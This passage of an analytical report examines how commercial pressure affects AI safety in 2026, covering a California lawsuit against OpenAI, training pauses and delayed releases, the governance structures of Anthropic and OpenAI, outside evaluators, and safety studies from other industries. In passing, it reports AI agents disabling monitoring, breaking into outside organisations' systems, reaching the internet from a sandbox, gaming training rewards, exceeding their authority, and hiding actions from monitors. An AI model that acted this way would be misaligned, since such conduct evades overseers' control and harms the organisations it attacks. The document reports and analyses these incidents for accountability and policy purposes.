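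The later passages the Associated Press quotes are about the models' behaviour and OpenAI's promises. Bonta notes, for example, that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring.

Bonta may have had no legal reason to document a motive, because he doesn't need to prove one to win a case about misleading statements or a nuisance. If the lawsuit goes forward, though, his office can demand internal records, which could reveal one. A single email in which a manager turned down monitoring to protect a schedule would be stronger evidence than all the references to culture.

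OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that later tests indicated the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. So the company already had adequate protection but wasn't using it in the test. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had focused monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. Monitoring takes a lot of computing power, so cost may have been a reason. But OpenAI didn't say so, and an honest mistake about which tests were dangerous would have led to the same gap.

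#### OpenAI's answer and the remedies

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem since July, as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said it had published a technical report and a separate independent one, told the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He complained that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a shared problem.

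He is right that other companies have had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. But a problem all the companies share could still have a commercial cause, because they compete with one another. His answer does more to counter the idea that OpenAI is unusually reckless than to defend its testing.

If a court counts violations by incident, the fines Bonta wants would be small. At $2,500 per violation, 80 incidents and two named defendants would come to $400,000. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power just to investigate the attack. A court might count violations another way, perhaps by the number of misled customers, and reach a far larger sum.

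A court order could matter more. California's suit would force OpenAI to use monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI says it now has both, but the order would stop it from quietly relaxing them when a rival was ahead or money was short.

### When the companies slowed down

In 2026 AI companies also delayed training, products and releases for safety reasons, sometimes at considerable cost. The table lists the main cases in order. Fewer details are public about the last two.

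| Decision | Length | Trigger | Likely cost | Before or after public harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic undid part of Mythos Preview's training, February | Three days of training | The model was gaming its rewards | Three days of training work | Before |
| Anthropic froze changes to its training environments, April | About a month | Faulty environments were outpacing checks | A month without new training tasks | Before |
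| Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers, April | Until early summer for most teams | Its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences | Most new product features | Before |
| OpenAI paused training of models meant for release, summer | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | "Great cost and delays", by its own account | After |
| OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, August | Several weeks | Signs that Astra was Critical | Later sales of its best model | After harm from other models |
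| Anthropic paused outside hacking tests and its riskier training, summer | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | Its models' break-ins at three organisations | Slower training and testing | After |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, September | 11 days | An agent in training reached the internet | Training time, plus heavy computing for security tests | After July's harm; the new incident was contained |
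| OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Still held back on 18 November | The model overstepped its authority in internal tests | Sales of a planned October release | Before harm from this model |
| Meta delayed a Muse model, by September | No public figure | Safety and security concerns | No public figure | No public harm reported |

#### Anthropic before and after July

Anthropic's spring measures are the strongest evidence that a company will give up speed before an accident forces it to. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by then the company was creating training environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error, faster than it could check them. Some of these environments rewarded cheating. The company had also accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because a model might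 learn to hide what it is thinking. During the month-long freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in use and repaired them before using them again.

The month-long freeze was probably only partly a sacrifice for safety. Flawed or impossible tasks also make a model worse at its job, so Anthropic would have had to repair many of them even if it cared only about sales.

About 150 Anthropic engineers moved from product work to security, reliability and privacy, and researchers joined them from model training. Product teams stopped work on most new features, and each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its usual work. If an engineer costs $1 million a year and the average stay was three months, the salaries came to about $38 million, and the missing features may have cost far more. Anthropic could afford this because its revenue was growing so fast.

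Much of this work protected Anthropic itself. The teams limited access to customer data and to its model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Theft of the weights could ruin the business. Anthropic acknowledges that it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by outside groups. Its models broke into the three organisations' systems through that gap. A single oversight is limited evidence, but it fits the theory that companies guard more closely against losses they would bear themselves.

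After those break-ins, Anthropic stopped the outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused its riskier training for several weeks while it built a filter that blocks attempted escapes. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had previously argued it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules. It had also dropped an earlier promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic therefore had no binding promise to pause when it did so, and it paused only after its models had harmed someone.

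#### OpenAI's two pauses

During its limited summer pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for models it meant to release but continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products. It moved safety and alignment experiments to its new, more secure systems first, so some capability work had to wait. Safety researchers seldom get such priority when chips are scarce.

OpenAI delayed Astra under its own framework. On 7 August the company announced that the model might reach the Critical level, and it slowed development while it strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models over hacking risks. Astra began to reach customers on 3 September, less than four weeks later. At the rates used for Anthropic,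 a four-week delay would cost between $280 million and $2.8 billion, although nobody outside OpenAI knows when Astra would otherwise have launched.

The large training run restarted on 28 August. About three weeks later, an agent in training used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot, even though its environment was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. It had its own AI agents attack its defences, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a connection for purposes such as logging, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

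These findings suggest that OpenAI resumed too early in August. The company could reply that a longer pause would not have helped, because it found the flaws only by using a vast amount of computing power to look for them, but the flaws were still present while it was training. When it resumed on 1 October, it cut training off from the live internet. Separately, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed every such flaw that affected its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

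The 11-day pause in September may have cost OpenAI less than its length suggests. Earlier that month, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra's users needed so much computing power, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Chips that weren't training a model could in principle have served paying customers. When demand is this strong, a pause in training postpones future revenue but may free chips to earn more now, so it is easier to afford than delaying a finished product.

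#### A cancelled launch and a delayed one

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority, Reuters reported in late September, citing The Wall Street Journal. On 18 November OpenAI still gave it as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Nobody had reported any harm from the model, and OpenAI gave up sales while its main rival was preparing to go public.

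OpenAI may also have been protecting its reputation, since customers dislike a model that exceeds its instructions. And it made the decision two months after the Hugging Face attack, while it was under investigation in California. Even so, this is the clearest public case of safety tests stopping a release.

Meta's delay is harder to assess. According to ETV Bharat, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and mentioned that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. A month earlier, PYMNTS had run the headline "OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas." Without the original launch date or the test results, outsiders can't tell whether safety caused the delay or the model wasn't ready.

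#### Why so many pauses followed an accident

The biggest interruptions to frontier training came after July. A purely commercial company would behave this way too, because after a public accident, managers expect the next one to bring harsher lawsuits, stricter laws and more lost customers. If the imaginary company came to expect a bill of $10 billion instead of $5 billion, the week of testing it had skipped would be worth $100 million, more than the $70 million cost of the delay. It would then run the test even though its values had not changed.

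The pause in August may have reflected what the companies learned from the attack as well as fear of another accident. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin the investigation that uncovered its own break-ins, and both companies found that they had relied too much on the isolation of their test environments. Managers who had not understood the danger before would also have paused once they learned of it.

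Nearly everything known about delays comes from the companies, which like to publicise their caution, while reports of hurried tests usually come from anonymous employees. The table leaves out delays that companies didn't disclose and skipped tests that caused no harm, so counting the cases on each side can't show which happens more often.

### An essay about slowing down and a new model

On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", the essay that helped unsettle the stock market. He proposed independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. The first was the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to admit evaluators too, according to the news agency ANI. He had already discussed a voluntary,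 coordinated pause with OpenAI's staff, Siddiqui reports, though getting rivals to agree may be difficult.

Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

A sceptic would say the release showed that the essay was marketing, and that Anthropic supports slowing down only if others have to slow down too. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and on this reading the essay made it look responsible while the new model supported its growth. If Amodei believed the frontier was moving too fast, he could have delayed the model by a few weeks. The launch came too late in September to add much to third-quarter revenue, but it gave investors a new product to consider before the listing in November.

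The more sympathetic reading is that Amodei asked for a slower pace across the industry, and Anthropic never promised to stop releasing models by itself. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a developer that slows down alone can lose. Anthropic had made the same distinction two weeks earlier, when it separated pacing within a company, which means putting safety first when it conflicts with speed, from coordination across the field. If Opus 5.5 passed all its tests in time, safety and speed did not conflict, and releasing it was consistent with everything the company had said.

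The sympathetic reading fits Amodei's words better, but it also means the essay placed almost no limit on what Anthropic could release. Embedded evaluators can report a hurried test, but that won't delay a release if the company may launch anyway. A coordinated slowdown would need an agreement, which nobody had made by the time of the release. Such an agreement could also raise the antitrust problem Felstead describes.

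A company doesn't develop a frontier model in ten days, so Opus 5.5 must have been nearly ready when the essay appeared, and Anthropic only had to decide whether to hold it back. The dates alone can't show whether the release was consistent with the essay, and the most useful evidence would be the testing schedule. If Anthropic shortened a planned test to meet the September date, the sceptics have a strong case. If it finished the tests and would have delayed the release after a bad result, the release is compatible with the essay, even though it advanced the frontier again.

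## Corporate structures and written commitments meant to protect safety from investors

Delaying Claude Opus 5.5 for more tests would have cost Anthropic's shareholders money. The company's legal form and who holds its votes determine whether directors may impose such a cost and whether anyone could stop them. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unusual structures meant to keep investors from making the final decisions on safety, and both have added written promises.

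### What Delaware law requires of directors

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's charter documents state its benefit as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI "for the long term benefit of humanity" (Willison, 2026). This wording is broad enough for a director to defend either releasing a useful model or withholding it.

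Delaware law gives directors wide discretion. They meet the balancing duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve.

The imaginary company in the worked example made the most money by spending $179 million on safety. Spending $512 million would have prevented about $1.3 billion of expected harm but left shareholders about $200 million worse off. Directors of a public benefit corporation could lawfully approve the larger budget, because they may count harm to outsiders, but the law wouldn't require them to. They could also approve the smaller one, because a reasonable person might weigh the same interests and choose it.

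Directors of ordinary companies also have some of this freedom, because they can justify safety work as protecting the company's reputation, and courts rarely second-guess them. They run into legal trouble when they openly give up profit to benefit others. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence at the classified-advertising site craigslist because its directors had used it to protect the site's community culture at the expense of shareholders' wealth. The public benefit form is most useful to directors who want to be candid about such a sacrifice.

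Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so the people who can challenge a company for too little safety are also the ones most likely to complain about too much. At a listed company, they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's first closing price, $2 million bought about 20,600 shares, while 2% of the company was worth more than $25 billion, so thousands of investors could probably bring a case. Someone injured in an AI accident could sue for the injury but could not enforce the balancing duty without owning shares.

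Anthropic warns shareholders that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even when that hurts the share price in the near term, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Its draft prospectus also says it chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety, The Straits Times reports. Directors could also have justified that choice on commercial grounds, since a smaller company may do better by focusing on coding tools.

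### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic separates ownership from control by using five classes of shares, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and staff | One vote per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | A single share with 50.1% of the general vote | No |
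| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Google, Amazon and other business partners | None on general matters, with some legal exceptions | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The Class F share keeps its 50.1% of the vote no matter how many new Class A shares Anthropic issues. Each founder also has 1.6% of the total vote through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express. The seven together therefore have about 61% of the vote, though they own only about a tenth of the company. A majority of them decides how to vote the Class F share, so any four founders can outvote everyone else, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

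Class N shares let Google and Amazon invest tens of billions of dollars without gaining a vote. The shares generally convert to Class A when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer. The number of public shareholders may therefore grow over time, but the founders' majority stays the same.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no financial stake in the company. The four directors it selects form a majority of the board, and the founders and Class A shareholders elect the other three. The founders have most of those votes, so in practice they choose all three. Two of these three directors are Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and the chair of its board.

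How much the trust protects safety depends on whom it appoints. Anthropic describes it as an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission. In 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, the founder of an alignment research centre. By autumn 2026 they included Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Neil Shah, a global health leader who chaired the trust. thezvi says it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

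The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board's safety and risk committee has two members: Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has useful experience running a company that has to stop selling its product when a trial goes badly. But neither man is an AI researcher, so they rely on staff to tell them what the tests found.

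The founders' control would end after a transition that begins once two or fewer of them or their successors remain in Founder LLC. The Class F share would then disappear, and directors would serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year. A hostile buyer could not replace the whole board in a single election, which would slow a takeover.

### A disputed release at Anthropic

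Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model. Its large investors want it on sale this month, but the four directors whom the trust elected want six more weeks of tests. Shareholders don't vote on product launches, so the investors have to persuade the board.

If the founders, the two Amodeis, side with the trust's four directors, at least six of the seven votes would be for waiting, and the investors would lose. The investors can't replace any of the six, because the trust chooses four of them and the founders control the other two seats. The investors can sell their shares or sue, but six weeks of testing is well within what a reasonable director might approve.

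If the founders side with the investors, the directors elected by the trust still outvote them four to three. That majority can order Dario Amodei to wait and dismiss him if he refuses. The trust itself cannot dismiss him, as an Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in 2023, when the trust elected only one of five directors.

This second victory is fragile. If one of the trust's four directors changes sides, the founders win the vote. The founders could also bypass the board, because they and the employees together can overrule the trust, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus. They would presumably do this by changing the trust's powers or its directors, which would take longer than a vote on a single release. The investors therefore need the founders' support, and the founders need the employees' support if none of the trust's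 directors changes sides.

Employees who own shares benefit from a higher share price. But thezvi reports that their special Class E votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The employees with the most votes have therefore given up part of their personal gain from a quick release, although a higher price would also mean more money for their charities.

Investors may once have been able to terminate Anthropic's trust without the founders. In June 2026, before the company's prospectus was public, Fortune (2026) described a paper that compared Anthropic with OpenAI and noted that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. If that rule survived the listing in the same form, outside investors could hardly reach a supermajority without the founders, who hold 61% of the vote.

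### OpenAI's board crisis

OpenAI's safety-minded board had clear legal power when it fired Altman in November 2023, saying he had lost its confidence. Its directors served a nonprofit and had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. Altman still returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and staff with valuable shares, and two of the directors who had removed him resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

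OpenAI's directors clearly had the right to fire Altman, but they had to reinstate him because Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who followed, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. If they had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with few, if any, researchers. Staff also had money at stake, since they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

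The crisis showed that employees and a major supplier can defeat directors whom investors have no power to remove. It was a poor test of whether a board can stop a dangerous product, because the directors complained about Altman's candour and did not ask him to delay a particular model. Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

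Anthropic's investors and customers asked that weekend whether the same thing could happen there. The company's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could. Her answer seems more realistic if the founders and staff are on the same side in a dispute, because they could all leave even if the trust's directors won the vote.

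### OpenAI after the restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' returns. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion, and kept the right to appoint all of the company's directors.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the plan after OpenAI accepted conditions. The main ones that concern safety are:

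- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is a stricter rule than the usual balance.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation. It can require safeguards and stop a release, even of a model that would otherwise be ready.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he may observe the company's meetings.
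- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, had to be people who did not also sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI has to tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

On paper, it is at least as plausible that OpenAI's foundation matters more than Anthropic's public benefit status, though Axios called the latter "a bigger deal." Anthropic's directors must weigh profit against safety, while OpenAI's must disregard profit on safety questions. Much depends on who decides what counts as a safety question. A manager could describe a shorter test schedule as a matter of efficiency, and directors would then weigh profit as usual.

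If the same dispute over a release arose at OpenAI, with investors wanting to launch and the committee objecting, the rules would let the committee block the launch whether or not Altman supported it. The Foundation's board could presumably replace the committee's members, but nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at first, so they would be deciding whether to overrule a check on themselves. The committee would also face the same situation as the 2023 board if Altman and most of the staff wanted the launch badly enough.

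Unlike Anthropic's trust, which has no such financial interest, the Foundation is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. At the October 2025 valuation, a delay that lowered OpenAI's value by 1% would have cost the Foundation about $1.3 billion that it could otherwise have given away. Its directors might therefore honestly believe that a quick release serves the charity.

OpenAI has public enforcers in state attorneys general, who can act when a charity neglects its purpose. The two who set the conditions can object if OpenAI breaks them. But a critic quoted by Fortune in June 2026 said that if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. California's 2026 lawsuit over OpenAI's testing relies on consumer-protection and nuisance law, so it is not a direct test of the conditions.

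Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued to enforce its charitable mission and lost in 2026. The restructuring therefore stands, and in practice the attorneys general are the outsiders best placed to hold the Foundation to its purpose.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary company whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes. DeepMind spent years trying to negotiate more legal independence from Google, but the talks failed in 2021. Alphabet's executives would make the final decision in a safety dispute there.

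Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the vote at Meta through special shares, and the company has no body like Anthropic's trust. Investors who wanted a faster or slower release could not force him to agree. Shareholders who campaigned on children's safety were also unable to force him.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that Elon Musk's SpaceX owns xAI. SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Musk's hands. xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's, but dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC later reported. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its mission.

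The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* places Anthropic's Class F share in the same tradition as Zuckerberg's supervoting shares. Such shares would help a founder resist investors equally well whether they opposed delaying a model or complained about safety. Anthropic differs mainly because the trust can outvote its founders on the board.

### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

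A written rule can protect safety work when leaders would rather not argue about it each time. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, said the company would pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports, and it presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

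Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in itbb, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*). The company argued that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Whether a careful company reduces risk by pausing depends on what its rivals do. Suppose its next model has a 3% chance of causing a disaster and a reckless rival's has a 5% chance. If the rival will build its model only if the careful company pauses, a pause raises the risk from 3% to 5%. If the rival will build its model either way, a pause lowers the combined risk from about 7.9% to 5%. Anthropic's reasoning fits the first case, but the market looks closer to the second, since several companies release powerful models every few months. A careful leader may also influence rivals and governments,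 which this calculation leaves out.

According to itbb, GovAI, an AI governance research centre, largely accepted Anthropic's reasoning. It agreed that no company can solve the problem alone, noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and considered an honest limit better than a promise nobody would keep. But it warned about the effect on other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

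The new condition weakens the promise when it would be most useful. A company with a large lead loses little by pausing, so it hardly needs a rule. When rivals are close, a pause may cost billions of dollars and managers have the strongest reasons to avoid one, but Anthropic now allows itself to continue in that situation.

Kaplan's explanation concerns competitors and doesn't mention shareholders. Since January, California had been able to fine companies for breaking their own frameworks, so the old promise had also become a legal risk, but a $1 million fine is too small to explain the change. Under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic's board approved changes after consulting the trust. If it followed the same process this time, the bodies meant to guard the mission agreed to give up the promise, or at least didn't prevent it. They may have found Kaplan's argument convincing.

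Anthropic paused its riskier training that summer, which showed that a company can be more cautious than it has promised to be. But outsiders have to trust the people in charge for any caution beyond those promises.

By summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had said they could support a pause if other companies agreed to one. The Future of Life Institute objects that nobody has committed to pausing first, and that the companies have not defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

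### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

A promise is easier to trust if someone outside the company can check it. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman promised to admit evaluators and give them access like an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, the day California filed its lawsuit. The table combines the descriptions in thezvi and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

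| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
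| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks; cannot publish results on models used only internally |

METR can choose what to look for within the training run, and Apollo can examine unreleased models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour. But the evaluators have much less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees (WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

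OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A safety researcher who wanted to report that managers had cut a test short would therefore need to be on OpenAI's list or let the company know. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other people, that no standards yet exist for such assessments, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

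Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information for security, to protect its intellectual property or because sharing it is technically difficult. OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from interviews only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which is valuable because readers will at least know where evidence is missing.

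The three safety researchers OpenAI fired that autumn consider the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he had watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary, given Altman's public statements. He said nobody had a good answer. The three have a grievance against the company, but the written terms support their main point. OpenAI's announcement referred to the White House accord, which calls for independent assessments, and did not mention Altman's broader pledge.

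thezvi points out that none of the four initial assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An evaluator checking this could see whether OpenAI had shortened a promised test to meet a launch date, evidence that most disputes over commercial pressure lack. Transluce comes closest, since it and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, that would include how test results inform release decisions.

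Anthropic's evaluators have also worked under restrictions, as METR's redacted report in October showed. Neither company lets evaluators stop a release, so their findings matter only if a board, a regulator or the public acts on them.

### Whether structure predicts safety practice

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index can be used to compare companies with different structures. It graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available up to 3 June. Seven experts chose their own weights and assigned grades, which the institute then averaged. The highest possible score is 4.3.

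| Company | Who has final control | Overall score | Governance grade | Risk assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founders and a trust | 2.66 | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | 2.01 | C- | C+ |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | 0.65 | F | D- |

The two companies with a body devoted to their mission came first and second. That result is partly circular, because company structure is one of the four governance indicators. A simple average of the letter grades in the five areas other than governance gives Anthropic 2.46, OpenAI 2.12, Google DeepMind 2.00, Meta 1.00 and xAI 0.54. The order stays the same, but Google DeepMind, which has no such body, nearly matches OpenAI and scores twice as high as Meta.

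The institute campaigns on AI risk, so it is not a neutral judge. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. One of its indicators credits companies for endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute also organised, and another credits them for answering its survey. The panel includes leading academics but also the heads of two advocacy groups. These choices probably favour companies that talk openly about catastrophic risk, as Anthropic does, but they are less likely to explain why xAI scored so far below Google DeepMind.

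Even a fair index could not prove that corporate structure improves safety, because people who already worry about AI risk are more likely to create a trust or a foundation and would probably spend more on safety under any legal form. Changes within a company are more informative. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the six months before the index while Zuckerberg's control stayed the same. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C after its restructuring, but its models and much else also changed in those months, so the drop cannot be attributed to the new structure.

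The index's findings on pause commitments are stronger evidence than its scores. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally as their models approached dangerous thresholds, and some cited competitors. They did so under a trust, a foundation, a corporate parent and a controlling founder, respectively. Competition explains this better than shareholders' votes, since shareholders had little power to demand it at any of the four companies.

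## Evidence from other industries on financial pressure and safety

Competition looks like the main reason four AI companies weakened their promises to pause. The AI record can't show how much investors contributed, because investor pressure and competition tend to rise together when a boom attracts money and rivals at the same time.

There are also too few AI companies for a reliable comparison. If two of the five best-known were under heavy investor pressure, they would have the two worst safety records one time in ten by chance alone. Failures are more likely to leak than successes, because an unhappy employee has more reason to call a journalist about a cancelled safety test than about one that went ahead as planned. AI companies don't publish their safety spending, so outsiders can't check whether it fell when investor pressure rose.

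Researchers who study factories, airlines, mines and nursing homes can compare many more companies than those who study AI, and they have official counts of injuries and deaths. They can't assign debts or owners at random, so the better studies use events that put financial pressure on some companies but not others.

### Debt, cash and busy periods

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied injuries at 25,380 American workplaces belonging to 2,251 firms between 2002 and 2009. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22% of its assets, the injury rate at its workplaces was 5.6% higher the following year. This estimate compares each workplace with itself over time, using the 7,918 that appear in the data more than once. Injury rates were correlated with a firm's earlier debt but not its later debt, which makes it less likely that accidents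 caused the borrowing.

Bad managers might still both borrow too much and neglect safety, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three events that changed how much cash firms had available for reasons unrelated to injuries. In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In the credit crisis of 2007 and 2008, firms with loans about to fall due struggled to replace them. Swings in the oil price changed how much cash oil companies could spend on their other businesses.

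In all three tests, more cash went with fewer injuries. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow implied 8.7% fewer injuries in the tax holiday test and 8.4% fewer in the oil price test, while a decrease of the same size implied 11.9% more in the credit crisis test. However, injury trends at the two groups of workplaces in the credit crisis test already differed before the crisis, and the oil price test covers only 19 oil companies. All three percentages also depend on estimates of how much cash each firm gained or lost.

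Pressure from lenders can also make workplaces less safe. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety got worse after firms broke the terms of their loans and creditors gained more control, and it attributes the decline to pressure to cut costs.

Airlines show a similar link between profit and safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the next year was 7.4% lower, for example 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own average, so it can't be explained simply by good managers running airlines that are both safe and profitable.

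The link was strongest at the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect at the largest. She suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration may supervise them more tightly. The main weakness of her study is that accidents are rare. Even with roughly 980 of them in her data, the main estimate is only borderline statistically significant, and the accident figures aren't enough to establish that large and small airlines differ. The difference is much clearer in reports of less serious incidents, but some airlines may report incidents more fully than others.

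Safety can worsen even when a company has plenty of money. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used changes in world metal prices to study American mines. When prices rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules rose substantially, because time spent on safety meant giving up more valuable output. Extra cash reduced injuries only when the value of the mine's own output did not also rise.

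### Earnings forecasts and stock market listings

A listed company that misses analysts' quarterly earnings forecast by a cent can lose a large part of its market value. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared firms that met or narrowly beat the forecast with firms that missed it or beat it comfortably. The study covered 868 firms from 2002 to 2011 and defined a narrow beat as no more than two cents a share, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*.

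*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that firms that narrowly met their earnings forecasts had injury rates roughly 12% higher than other firms. At these firms, injuries rose with workloads and with cuts to discretionary spending, such as training and supervision. The link between narrowly meeting forecasts and injuries was weaker where unions were strong, where injuries raised a firm's insurance costs, and where firms depended on government contracts that a poor safety record could endanger.

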